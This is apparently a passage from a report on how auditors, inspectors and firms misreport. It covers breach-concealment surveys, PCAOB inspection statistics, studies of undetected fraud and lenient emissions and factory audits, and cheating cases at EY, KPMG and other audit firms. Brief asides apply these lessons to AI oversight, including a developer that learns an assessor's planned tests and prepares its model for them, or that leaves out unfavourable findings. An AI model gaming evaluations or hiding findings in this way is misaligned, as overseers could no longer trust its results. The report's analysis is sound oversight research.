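Sussman (2026), in *Why Are So Many Security Professionals Keeping Breaches Quiet?*, an article on Bitdefender's website, says that roughly half of the 2026 respondents had experienced a breach or incident. The 55.2% covers only that group, so it represents about 330 people, or 28% of everyone surveyed. It can't be compared with the other two figures. Nor does the 28% show that the problem halved in a year, since some of the other respondents may have received such an instruction earlier. Sussman puts all three figures on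 one trend line and describes the latest as a plateau. Cybersecurity Dive (2026), a trade publication, also reported a plateau and gave the 55% as a share of "workers", without saying that it covered only those who had experienced a breach or incident.

The increase from 2023 to 2025 is better supported, but Bitdefender overstates it. The 2025 survey replaced Spain, where 35% had reported an instruction in 2023, with Singapore, where 76% did. Across the five countries in both surveys, the average rose by about 11 percentage points, from 43% to 54%, compared with almost 16 points in the headline figures. That rise is too large to be due to sampling chance alone, but the 2025 survey also included smaller companies, which may handle breaches differently.

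The differences between countries also need to be interpreted with care. In 2023, 71% of American respondents had been told to keep a breach quiet, compared with 44% in the United Kingdom, 35% in Germany and 27% in France. Among American respondents, 55% admitted to having kept a breach quiet, compared with 15% in Germany. A Bitdefender director suggested in TechTarget's *42% of IT leaders told to maintain breach confidentiality* (2023) that heavy fines under European data-protection law might explain the gap between the United States and Europe.

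A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that Americans had more breaches to keep quiet about. Three-quarters of the American respondents worked at companies that had suffered a breach or leak in the previous year, compared with 42% of the French. The 2026 figures support this explanation, because they cover only people with a recent incident and show a much smaller gap than in 2023. The United States still came first, at 69%, but France was just under 50%.

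Singapore's figure fell from 76% in 2025 to between 50% and 57% in 2026, while Germany's rose from 48% to 57%. Corporate culture is unlikely to change that fast in opposite directions. More plausible causes are the change in who the question covered and the small number of people surveyed in each country.

Bitdefender also benefits from alarming results, which bring publicity and make security products look more necessary. Its press releases call the findings independent, but Bitdefender commissioned the surveys, and the releases do not explain how Censuswide found its respondents or how many people declined to take part. The figures are still plausible, because investigators have proved that some companies concealed breaches, and hundreds of respondents have no obvious reason to invent instructions to conceal them. But an academic survey with a published sampling method would be better evidence.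 The Bitdefender surveys can support the claim that pressure to conceal breaches is common, but they can't establish a precise rate or a steady trend.

The surveys also don't show why companies want silence. Bitdefender's staff have offered several reasons, including fear of fines, lost customers and a culture in which nobody wants to admit a mistake. Another, according to Sussman's article, is that criminals who once announced themselves on every employee's screen now sometimes approach the IT team privately and offer confidentiality as part of the ransom deal. Only a handful of people then know about the breach, and those who agreed to pay couldn't report it without exposing their own decision. An AI developer that restricts knowledge of a serious incident to a small team, even for good security reasons, also reduces the number of people who could report it.

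## Statistical signs of misreporting

Some misreporting leaves traces in records that nobody collected for research, such as inspection files, share prices and test results. In Gujarat, for instance, auditors' pollution readings bunched just below the legal limit. Unlike surveys, studies of such records don't depend on what people are willing to admit, and they can cover thousands of companies. But the accuracy of their estimates depends on what researchers assume honest records would have looked like.

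### What inspectors find in audit files

In its latest inspections, the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, reviewed parts of 780 audits by 143 firms (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). Inspectors choose a few areas of each audit, such as revenue, then read the working papers and interview the auditors. Their most serious finding is a Part I.A deficiency, which means the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The table shows the share of inspected audits with at least one such deficiency.

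| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four in the United States | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer listed clients | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

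A deficiency is not proof of dishonesty. In one common deficiency, the auditor relies on a report from the client's computer system without testing whether it is accurate and complete. She may have forgotten, misunderstood the standard, run out of time or knowingly skipped the test, and a Part I.A finding could reflect any of these.

A deficiency also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), an article from the audit industry's own association, reports that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. This is somewhat reassuring, but a company restates its accounts only after someone finds the error.

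Inspections can also miss dishonesty. An auditor who skips a test and writes convincing working papers for it leaves a file that looks complete, and most inspections take place months after the audit. The PCAOB is cutting the time firms have to finalise their files from 45 days to 14 days after the audit report, partly to reduce the opportunity for improper changes before an inspection.

The rates don't describe audits in general either, because inspectors favor riskier audits. At the firms they inspect every year, they choose about three-quarters of the audits for their risk and most of the rest at random, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). The firms have no say in the choice. In 2024, the staff expected to report Part I.A deficiencies in about 37% of the audits chosen for risk and 19% of those chosen at random.

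The random picks are a better guide to ordinary work. Their rate of serious deficiencies had halved from 39% in 2023, but the share with a deficiency of any kind rose over the same year from 67% to 76%. Auditors may have corrected their serious deficiencies but not their minor ones, or inspectors may have changed which deficiencies they count as serious. The staff also began making certain checks on every audit in 2024, which could have turned up more minor deficiencies.

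### Why the deficiency rate fell

The Big Four's improvement is too large to be explained by which audits happened to be inspected. Inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in about 50 of 255 audits in 2024 and 20 of 256 in 2025. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, puts the odds that chance explains the drop at 1 in 14,000. (He had an AI model do the calculation and checked it himself.) Odds of that order are plausible given the counts, but they can't show whether the auditors or the inspectors changed.

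The firms say their work improved. EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). The PCAOB's staff had attributed the smaller improvement in 2024 to more in-person work, better training and closer supervision. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said the board was still working to identify what had produced the 2025 results.

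Inspectors might also have chosen easier audits, but a shift from risk-based to random selection can't by itself explain the 60% fall in the Big Four's deficiency rate. At the 2024 rates, a sample with three-quarters of its audits chosen for risk would have a deficiency rate of about 33%, and an entirely random one would have 19%, so even a switch to purely random selection would cut the rate by only about 40%. Ho and Flook report that inspectors still chose most audits for risk in 2025, though their idea of a risky audit may have changed.

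Kramer suspects that the regulator became more lenient. Since the change of administration in 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of that board's members and cut the board's budget and staff. Enforcement also slowed. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 actions over audits in 2025 before the previous chair left in July, and five afterwards.

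Audit firms can also get findings removed. A firm has 30 days to object to the board about a draft of its inspection report, and it can later ask the SEC to review the final version, all confidentially. Kramer's main clue is that the latest Big Four reports are dated from 21 May to 22 July 2026, whereas all four had the same date a year earlier. The spread could mean that some firms contested their findings. EY's report was the last. Logothetis and his chief of staff both used to work at EY, as did the SEC's chief accountant, and Kramer wants confirmation that all three stayed out of any decision about EY's report. He has no evidence that anyone intervened improperly, and he calls his explanation speculative.

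Some evidence points the other way. Ho and Flook say preliminary findings had already indicated an improvement in 2025, before Logothetis took office in February 2026. Deficiency rates also fell steeply at the smaller American firms that inspectors visit every year, which have much less political influence than the Big Four. And the Big Four's 8% looks less strange over a longer period. According to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025), their rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, before it peaked at 26% in 2022, the year Kramer's comparison starts.

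Part of the improvement is probably real, but nobody outside the PCAOB can say how much. The fall in the figures is evidence of better auditing only if inspectors applied the same standard to similar audits in both years. Independent reviewers could check this by regrading a mixture of old and new files without knowing which year each came from. An "auditor of auditors" for AI would need a similar check, because otherwise a fall in reported faults could mean either better evaluations or weaker inspections.

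Comparisons may soon become harder. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that Logothetis wants inspectors to use the audit firms' own internal assessments to identify risky clients. The firms probably know best where their problems are, but using their assessments would give them some influence over what inspectors look at.

### Fraud that nobody catches

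Inspection results are a poor measure of misconduct that leaves the paperwork in order. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how much corporate fraud normally stays hidden. Andersen was one of the five largest audit firms and audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. An accounting scandal at one of its clients, the energy company Enron, broke in late 2001 and brought down both companies.

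Andersen's other clients suddenly came under suspicion. They had to hire new auditors, who did not want to inherit a scandal, while journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) searched for the next Enron. Companies with other auditors faced less of this scrutiny. The comparison works as follows:

1. Before the scandal, fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies.
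2. Afterwards, the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud that Andersen's former clients had already begun.
3. The rate at which fraud surfaced among those clients therefore shows how common it really was in both groups.
4. Dividing the rate at which it surfaced among other companies by this true rate gives the share of fraud that normally gets caught.

Suppose 6% of the companies in each group had committed fraud. If the fraud came to light at 6% of Andersen's former clients but only 2% of the other companies, then normal scrutiny caught a third of the fraud at those other companies.

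Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They used four measures to count misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The counts in the table are calculated from the totals and ratios in the paper.

| Type of misconduct | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Share normally caught |
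|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that an auditor helped to expose | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Restated accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Shareholder lawsuits alleging securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| SEC enforcement over accounting or auditing | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

The paper's best estimate combines the top two rows, because new auditors were most likely to discover those kinds of misconduct. It implies that about a third of fraud gets caught, with a margin of error from 24% to 45%. Only seven former Andersen clients are in the top row, and if three of those cases had stayed hidden, that row's figure would have been 51% instead of 29%. There are enough restatements to make the combined estimate much steadier, but they are also the weakest evidence of fraud.

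Between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies in an average year were committing securities fraud that later led to a lawsuit. If those were a third of the companies committing fraud, the total was about 10%. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that "fraud" is a loose word here. In one of their datasets, they excluded lawsuits that courts dismissed or that settled for small sums, but companies settle such cases before a court rules on intent, so some may have been honest mistakes or disputes over accounting rules.

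The second step is almost certainly false, since the scrutiny can't have exposed all the fraud. About a quarter of the former clients kept the same audit partner, who took the account to a new firm. But this error makes the estimate conservative. If the scrutiny found only 80% of the fraud among Andersen's former clients, the true share caught elsewhere would be about 27% instead of 33%.

A mistake in the first step would be far more damaging. If Andersen's clients had committed three times as much fraud as other companies, the same figures could have arisen even if every fraud had come to light. Dyck and colleagues tested whether Andersen's clients committed more fraud by comparing the two groups in 1998–2000. Auditors exposed fraud at 1.9% of Andersen's clients and 2.0% of the others, and none of eight measures showed significantly more misconduct among Andersen's clients.

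Several of those measures count only misconduct that somebody caught. If Andersen had been lenient, it would have exposed less of its clients' fraud, so they could have looked similar to other companies even if they were worse. Two statistical scores are better evidence because they estimate the risk of manipulation from a company's own accounts and don't depend on what the auditor reported. They put Andersen's clients at the same risk as other companies or slightly lower. Dishonest accounts can distort these scores too, but probably not enough to hide a threefold difference.

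The paper also repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, after the special scrutiny had faded. The gap disappeared for restatements and SEC enforcement, and the remaining gap in lawsuits could have been chance. So Andersen's former clients don't seem to have been permanently more prone to fraud, and the earlier discoveries weren't just frauds that would have come to light a few years later anyway. But these companies had different auditors by then, so the test can't rule out that Andersen had allowed more fraud than other auditors did.

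The new auditors may also have been unusually strict. An auditor taking over from Andersen could protect itself by making a client restate accounts that another auditor would have accepted. Such strictness would make hidden misconduct look more common than it was, particularly in the restatement figures.

The study doesn't show how many auditors lied, since some may have honestly missed the fraud. It does suggest that people could find much of the fraud once they had a strong reason to look. Published AI incidents are probably an undercount for the same reason, though the one-third figure has no particular relevance to AI.

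### Cyberattacks that companies keep quiet

Companies can also hide cyberattacks, as many of Bitdefender's respondents said theirs had. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, looked for evidence of this in share prices. They collected data on 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. Companies disclosed 143 of the attacks before outsiders discovered them, or at the same time. In another 47 cases, the company had known about the attack for at least two days and still hadn't disclosed it when outsiders found out. The companies treated the other 86 as immaterial, either by saying so or by not responding to reports of them.

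The 47 cases are 17% of the total, but this is not the share of attacks that companies withhold, because the data don't include attacks that were successfully hidden. Amir and colleagues note that independent sources recorded more than 20,000 breaches in the American private sector over roughly the same period, while listed companies disclosed only about 300. These counts don't give a rate of concealment either, since many of the 20,000 breaches probably happened at unlisted companies, which have no public shareholders to inform.

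Instead, the paper estimates how strongly investors must suspect an attack before disclosing it becomes worthwhile for a manager. It uses a theory that the accounting scholar Ronald Dye published in 1985. A manager who discloses an attack sees the share price fall by the damage it caused. If he keeps quiet, investors who suspect that he may be hiding something lower the price a little anyway. He discloses only if the damage is smaller than this penalty for silence:

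penalty for silence = chance that he is hiding an attack, according to investors × average damage of hidden attacks

Managers therefore admit to small attacks and hide large ones. Share prices are consistent with this, falling by an average of 0.72% in the month after the news when the company had disclosed the attack promptly and by 3.56% when outsiders had exposed it.

Amir and colleagues used these averages to work backwards to the investors' suspicion. They assumed that the damage from disclosed attacks is spread evenly between zero and the largest loss a manager would admit to. If the average is 0.72%, the largest is twice that, or 1.44%. At that point the manager gains nothing by choosing either course, so 1.44% must also be the penalty for silence:

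chance of a hidden attack, according to investors = (2 × 0.72) / 3.56 = 40%

So managers disclose attacks when investors already think there is a 40% chance that one has happened. The 40% is a measure of investors' suspicion, not the share of attacks that companies hide. If investors thought the chance was only 5% and hidden attacks were just as damaging, the penalty for silence would be about 0.18%, and a manager would gain by hiding anything worse than that.

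The 40% is a rough estimate. Measuring price changes over three days instead of a month gives 45%. Without the assumption that damage is evenly spread, the data support only a minimum of about 20%, since the largest loss that managers disclose can't be smaller than the average one.

The estimate's weakest assumption is that the hidden attacks outsiders discovered are typical of all hidden attacks. Large attacks have more victims, so outsiders are more likely to notice them. Customers and card companies revealed a breach at the retailer Target that involved about 40 million payment cards, but outsiders might never discover a small theft of internal documents. If the average hidden attack actually cost 1.8% of a company's value, the estimate would double to 80%. The evidence that managers hide the worst attacks would also be weaker, because large hidden attacks would be over-represented in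 the data even if managers chose what to hide at random.

Investors may also punish a company for concealment itself, which would make the hidden attacks look more damaging than they were. Amir and colleagues checked for this using the companies' own damage estimates and an index based on the type of data, the number of stolen records and the source of the breach. The hidden attacks were more severe on both measures. This largely answers the concern about punishment, but not the one about the selection of large attacks.

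Other evidence in the paper fits the idea that managers respond to the risk of exposure. Companies that withheld news of attacks had fewer financial analysts following them, weaker corporate governance and a lower risk of lawsuits. In a follow-up study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading at companies that withheld this news, which suggests that some managers understood how much it mattered. Managers were less likely to trade before disclosure where state law clearly required them to report attacks, but tended to trade on what they were withholding when companies had more discretion over what to disclose. AI developers also have a lot of discretion in deciding which findings are serious enough to publish, and outsiders would struggle to discover many of those they leave out.

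### What makes inspectors lenient

Large sets of inspection records can also show which circumstances go with lenient reports. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities in the United States. A car that fails has to be repaired, so many drivers want a facility that will pass it. Where regulations restrict what a facility can charge, it can't easily attract these drivers with a lower price, but it can offer an easier test.

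Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. New facilities seem to have used leniency to win their first customers. Competition usually improves a service for the person who pays, and these customers wanted a pass, even though leniency meant dirtier air for the public.

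This reading holds only if similar cars are equally clean wherever their owners have them tested. If drivers in areas with many facilities maintain their cars better, pass rates there would be higher even if every test was honest. Differences in maintenance are less able to explain the pattern of lost customers, though a driver with several other facilities nearby might switch after a failed test out of annoyance. The results are evidence against the idea that an AI developer with more evaluators to choose from would get more honest reports. If the developer makes the choice, it might get more lenient ones.

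In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international companies. The auditors checked for problems such as unsafe conditions and illegal working hours. They reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when the team was all male.

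Some of these differences probably have little to do with honesty. A poorly trained auditor may report fewer violations because she notices fewer, while an auditor paid by the factory may notice violations and leave them out. An auditor who has visited before may leave violations out because she has become friendly with the managers, as Tirole's theory predicts, or may miss them because she looks less carefully at a place she already knows.

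The study has to assume that, after its adjustments, factories had similar numbers of violations regardless of who inspected them or who paid. But a factory may volunteer to pay for an audit because it expects a good result, and one that an auditor revisits may have fixed the problems she found the first time. In either case, even an honest audit would find fewer violations. A longer list of violations is also not always more accurate, since a strict team can record trivial or mistaken findings. The Gujarat experiment used random assignment and back-checks to avoid both problems.

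Even so, the result about payment agrees with that experiment, so it deserves more confidence than the study alone could justify. The finding about all-male teams has no such support here, and it would be a mistake to choose AI evaluators based on it.

Both studies needed thousands of similar inspections. Few organisations test advanced AI models, and they use different tests on systems that keep changing, so a comparable analysis of AI evaluators isn't yet possible. It would become easier if evaluators recorded who paid for each test, who carried it out, whether they had worked with the developer before and what they found.

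## Cases from audit firms

Large sets of records can suggest that inspectors are lenient, but they rarely show what any one person knew. Disciplinary orders often do, because regulators can demand emails and question staff. But most of these orders are settlements, so no court has tested the findings. In the cases below, EY and KPMG admitted the facts in their American settlements, while the Dutch firms and BF Borgers neither admitted nor denied the findings.

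### Exam cheating at EY

In most American states, accountants have to pass an ethics exam to get a licence. To keep it, they take regular courses that end in a test. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2022), 49 of EY's audit staff in the United States sent or received answer keys to the ethics exam between 2017 and 2021. Hundreds more cheated on course tests, including some on ethics. Many said they had been too busy to study or had already failed several times.

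A significant number of EY employees knew that colleagues were cheating and said nothing, although the firm's code required them to report it. Many of these employees said they hadn't realised that sharing answers counted as cheating, or that they didn't want to get anyone into trouble.

In an earlier case, between 2012 and 2015, more than 200 EY auditors exploited a software flaw that let them pass tests with a single correct answer. EY punished them and repeatedly warned everyone else. In June 2019, after the SEC fined KPMG $50 million partly for exam cheating, the head of EY's American firm told all staff that sharing answers was "highly unethical". After that message, 91 auditors still asked for, used or passed on answer keys. EY had added no new way to detect cheating, so staff had little reason to think they would be caught.

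The SEC asked EY about cheating complaints on 19 June, the day of that message, and wanted an answer by the next day. The same day, an employee told a manager about getting an email from a colleague with the answers to an ethics exam. EY's reply to the SEC listed five other matters, none of which suggested a current problem. Its senior lawyers knew about the new tip by 21 June, and by October they and senior managers knew that the cheating went beyond a few people in one office. EY did not correct its reply. It spent four more months investigating and preparing a plan before it told the PCAOB, which told the SEC in March 2020.

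The SEC fined EY $100 million, but one commissioner dissented. In *When Voluntary Means Mandatory and Forever*, Peirce (2022) accepted the SEC's case about cheating but not its case about EY's reply to the agency. She argued that nobody could expect a tip to reach headquarters within a day, and that no law required EY to update its answer to a voluntary request. Her first point is persuasive, since the SEC did not establish that the lawyers who reviewed the reply knew about the tip when EY sent it. Her second point affects whether EY's silence counts as misreporting, because the definition covers silence only when a report is owed. AI regulators could avoid this dispute by stating in each request that the developer must correct its answer if it learns more.

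### What KPMG Netherlands told its regulators

The false statements at KPMG Netherlands are harder to excuse because some of the people who approved them had themselves cheated. The PCAOB's *In the Matter of Marc Hogeboom* (2024) found that from 2017 to 2022, hundreds of staff, including partners, shared answers to mandatory tests on subjects such as American auditing rules, professional integrity and independence. The order gives no exact number, but DutchNews.nl (2025) reports that the firm confirmed at least 500.

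Marc Hogeboom ran the firm's audit practice from 2020 and sat on its management board. In 2018 he had a subordinate sit with him and help him with a test. In 2019 another subordinate sent him answers. Hogeboom told the subordinate this was wrong but didn't report it, and in 2020 he got several members of his team to help him with further tests. The chairman of the supervisory board, which oversees the management board, also had help with two tests in 2021. He left for a meeting during one of them, and a staff member finished it for him.

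The PCAOB and the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) were both investigating by February 2022. The table compares what the firm told them with what some of its leaders knew.

| Date | What the firm told the regulators | What some of its leaders knew |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | There were no signs of cheating, so it had not investigated | Hogeboom and the supervisory chairman had cheated |
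| June 2022 | There were still no signs | The same |
| July to December 2022, in three submissions | It had seen no signs before a whistleblower's report in July | The same |
| 29 November 2022, by video | It was sincerely trying to investigate thoroughly | Hogeboom was in the meeting and corrected nothing |
| December 2022 to June 2023 | It made no correction | The chief executive also knew of one incident |
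| After a second whistleblower's report in June 2023 | Hogeboom and the chairman had cheated | The leaders had now told each other |

In *Chair Williams Press Conference Remarks*, Erica Williams, then chair of the PCAOB, said that the chief executive had learned the submissions were inaccurate and had told nobody for months. The order gives a more complicated account. Hogeboom had received the answers in 2019, but he told the chief executive that this had happened between 2015 and 2017 and that he had reported it to the head of compliance. She believed him and didn't check. Even his version contradicted the firm's claim that it had seen no signs of cheating before July 2022, so she had reason to correct the record.

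Both boards received the first false submission for review, and the management board approved all the later ones. Most of the reviewers may have believed what they read. Extra reviewers gave little protection here because those who knew the truth had the most to lose from telling it. The firm's first answer was also circular. It said it had not looked for cheating because it had no signs of any, but it had no signs because it had not looked. Yet it had known since 2020 that hundreds of people at a KPMG centre in India, some of whom worked on its audits, had shared answers.

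The PCAOB fined the firm $25 million, the largest penalty it has ever imposed. It also fined Hogeboom $150,000 and barred him from working for the audit firms it regulates.

### The other Dutch firms and KPMG Australia

After the scandal at KPMG broke in 2022, the AFM ordered the other large Dutch firms to investigate themselves. Deloitte admitted in October 2023 that some of its staff had swapped test answers, and PwC and EY made similar admissions in late 2024, according to DutchNews.nl (2025). In June 2025 the PCAOB (2025) fined Deloitte and PwC $3 million each and EY $2.5 million. It found that hundreds of people at each firm, including partners, had shared answers between 2018 and 2022. At Deloitte and PwC the cheating extended to senior leaders. Here too, some of the tests were about independence and integrity.

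All three firms had known about the American KPMG case since June 2019. *US Regulator Fines Dutch Affiliates of Deloitte, EY, PwC $8.5M* (Ho, 2025) quotes the orders on how slowly the firms reacted. PwC, for example, began adding warnings to its tests in 2020 but still hadn't added them to every mandatory test by the end of 2022.

The three fines together were about a third of KPMG's. The PCAOB said the firms had cooperated to an extraordinary degree, and that it would otherwise have fined them far more. The SEC likewise fined KPMG, which reported its own misconduct, half as much as EY, although the case against KPMG was arguably worse. If firms expect to pay much more for misleading investigators than for the original offence, they have a reason to admit the offence when investigators ask. But the accounting scholar Robert Pawlewicz told CFO Dive that the PCAOB, which Republican lawmakers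 were trying to abolish, may have accepted lower fines from the Dutch firms to finish the cases in time.

Similar cases have occurred in other countries. In 2024 the PCAOB fined Deloitte's firms in Indonesia and the Philippines $1 million each. The Accountant reports that more than 200 people took part in Indonesia and that the participants in the Philippines included audit partners.

KPMG Australia paid a fine in 2021 after more than 1,100 of its staff had shared answers, according to Scottish Financial News' *KPMG Australia penalises partner for using AI to cheat*. In February 2026 the firm disclosed that it had caught 28 people using AI in internal tests since the previous July. One was a partner licensed to audit companies, and the other 27 were managers or more junior staff. The partner was taking a course about AI. According to International Accounting Bulletin, participants were told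 to download a manual, and the partner uploaded it to an AI tool to answer a question. KPMG's monitoring software detected this, and the firm fined the partner more than A$10,000.

This is the mildest of the cases, since the partner apparently had the manual to consult anyway. How it became public is more troubling. According to The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test*, Australia's corporate regulator said that audit firms don't have to report such misconduct because partners are supposed to report themselves to their professional body. Outlook Business' *KPMG Australia Partner Fined $7,000 for Using AI to Cheat in Training* adds that the regulator had received no formal report from KPMG before some of the cases appeared in the press.

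### The stolen inspection lists

KPMG's 2019 settlement in the United States also covered a scheme to defeat the PCAOB's inspections. Inspectors had found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they reviewed in 2013, and the firm wanted better results. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), the firm hired Brian Sweet, who had helped inspect its audits for the PCAOB. He brought a confidential list of the audits that inspectors planned to review in 2015. Sweet testified that a senior partner, David Middendorf, told him to remember who was paying him.

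That list came too late to be much use, because KPMG had already locked almost all the files. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB employee who had just missed a promotion, called a former colleague at KPMG and read out the next list, which named 13 clients. KPMG had already signed its audit reports on them but still had time to finalise the files. Senior staff reviewed the files for seven banks and suggested changes for the audit teams to make. To hide the reason, one partner told colleagues that the reviews were routine and covered all 35 banks in a monitoring programme.

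KPMG's inspection results improved sharply. Inspectors had often criticised how KPMG checked the money that banks set aside for bad loans, but in 2016 they had no such criticism and singled out two of the seven audits as especially good. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks and found deficiencies in this area in six. If inspectors had reviewed all seven original audits, and all 17 audits were equally likely to be deficient, the chance that all six deficient audits would be among the ten replacements is less than 2%.

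The inspectors who reviewed those files may have reported exactly what they saw, but a leak from their own organisation was enough to make their reports misleading. The leak shows why it matters that the auditors in Gujarat did not know which readings the back-checkers would repeat. Similarly, an AI developer that learned which tests an outside assessor planned to run could prepare its model for them.

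The case also illustrates Tirole's point that an inspector's hidden reward need not be money. Cynthia Holder, the former colleague Wada phoned, had herself passed confidential information to Sweet while she still worked at the PCAOB. At the time, Sweet was urging KPMG to hire her, and it later did.

The scheme ended in 2017, after Wada passed on another list. Middendorf called the list "too good not to use". When Sweet warned one partner about a coming inspection, the partner suspected that the firm had inside information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB.

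Six people were later convicted of federal fraud charges, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger*. None of those convictions stood. In 2023 prosecutors accepted that the inspection plans did not count as property under the fraud law they had used, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Prosecutors to Drop Fraud Charges in KPMG Cheating Scandal* (2023). KPMG admitted the events, so they are not in doubt, but the reversal weakens the threat of prison for anyone tempted to leak such plans. A body that inspects AI evaluators would need to know in advance which law protects its inspection plans.

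### Invented audits at BF Borgers

The SEC (2024) found that staff at BF Borgers, a small American firm with one audit partner, copied the working papers from clients' previous audits, changed the dates and presented them as new. The papers described planning meetings that never took place and reviews that nobody had done. The firm's owner, Benjamin Borgers, directed this false sign-off of whole audits.

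The firm had 369 clients whose public filings used its work between January 2021 and June 2023. According to the SEC's headline figure, the firm skipped a required second review for more than 1,500 of those filings. King & Spalding's *SEC Ordered Permanent Suspensions and Civil Penalties of $14 Million* (2024) quotes the order's more exact count of at least 1,625, or at least 75% of the clients' filings. The count includes quarterly reports, which an auditor checks less thoroughly than annual accounts. More than 500 filings contained an audit report that falsely claimed to meet PCAOB standards.

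The firm and its owner paid $14 million, and the SEC permanently barred both from auditing the companies it regulates. DeAngelo's reasoning implies that a firm with 369 clients should have been afraid to cheat any of them, because it would lose the rest if it were exposed. One case can't refute a claim about averages, but a large client list didn't protect this firm's clients. Borgers may have thought exposure unlikely, or may have been unable to do so many audits properly.

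### What a training test reveals

Some people object that exam cheating has little to do with auditing. An auditor who copies answers on a lease accounting test may still check a client's leases carefully, and the exam cases concern training records, not particular audit opinions. Pawlewicz mentions the related criticism that regulators overreach when they punish such cheating, but disagrees with it.

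The AFM argues in *PCAOB imposes administrative fine of $ 25 mln on KPMG Accountants Nederland* (2024) that auditors sell trust and can't do so credibly if their own integrity is in doubt. That is more a principle than evidence. A better argument is that a licensing body relies on a test result as a report that someone has learned the material, just as the reader of an audit file relies on a signature as a report that someone has done the work. EY's staff blamed their workload for cheating, and the AFM listed time pressure among the causes at the Dutch firms. Auditors give similar reasons for signing off steps early.

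The exam cases are fairly good evidence that many auditors will certify something false when they think it doesn't matter, but weak evidence of how those auditors behave when they think it matters.

False statements to inspectors affect oversight much more directly than cheating does. Far fewer people made them, but those people controlled what the regulator heard. At KPMG Netherlands, hundreds of staff cheated, while the order identifies four current or former leaders who kept quiet about cheating among the firm's leaders. King & Spalding's *PCAOB Sanctions International Audit Firm for Violations of PCAOB Rules* (2025) describes a case at PwC Singapore, where the internal office that tested whether staff had properly declared their financial interests spent almost two years understating how often they had failed to. Its figures made the firm look more independent than it was.

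### Who exposed the cases

| Case | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| EY, software flaw | An internal whistleblower reported it in 2014 |
| EY, answer keys | An employee told a manager; EY investigated and eventually told the PCAOB |
| KPMG in the United States, inspection lists | A partner became suspicious, and KPMG told the PCAOB |
| KPMG Netherlands | Regulators were already investigating when two internal whistleblowers came forward |
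| Deloitte, PwC and EY in the Netherlands | The AFM ordered the firms to investigate themselves |
| KPMG Australia, AI in tests | Monitoring software flagged it |
| BF Borgers | The SEC credits its own staff |

In four of the seven cases, the decisive information came from someone inside the firm. At KPMG Netherlands, regulators had been asking questions for months and had received two false answers before the first whistleblower came forward, and it took a second whistleblower to expose Hogeboom.

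But such people are rare. Nobody at KPMG in the United States reported the exam cheating to the firm's ethics hotline before the firm began investigating. If 500 people know about misconduct and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is less than 1%. When hundreds stay silent for years, either each person's chance of speaking up is tiny or they share a reason to keep quiet, such as having taken part themselves. An AI developer shouldn't assume that someone will report a problem just because many of its staff know about it.

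These cases can't show how common misreporting is. Regulators count the people they catch, seldom say how many others they examined, and don't learn about misreporting that stays hidden. The number of cases also depends on how hard regulators look. The PCAOB's enforcement slowed after its leadership changed in 2025, and Pawlewicz expected to hear about fewer exam cases under a new board. Such a drop wouldn't be evidence that auditors were cheating less.

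The Netherlands comes closest to an exception, because the Dutch regulator, the AFM, made all the large firms look for cheating. All of the Big Four found it, three of them only after the scandal at KPMG. This doesn't give a rate for individual auditors, but it shows that a firm with no known cases may not have searched. HRD's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach* reports a similar point from KPMG Australia's chief executive, who said the firm found people misusing AI in tests as soon as it began monitoring in 2024.

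## Cases from cybersecurity and compliance

No regulator inspects security testers or compliance assessors the way the PCAOB inspects auditors. The public learns about their misconduct mostly from criminal trials, lawsuits and leaks, which vary widely in how much they prove. In the cases below, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, and three incident responders pleaded guilty. Nobody has proved the accusations against the software company SolarWinds or the compliance start-up Delve.

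### A ransom disguised as a reward

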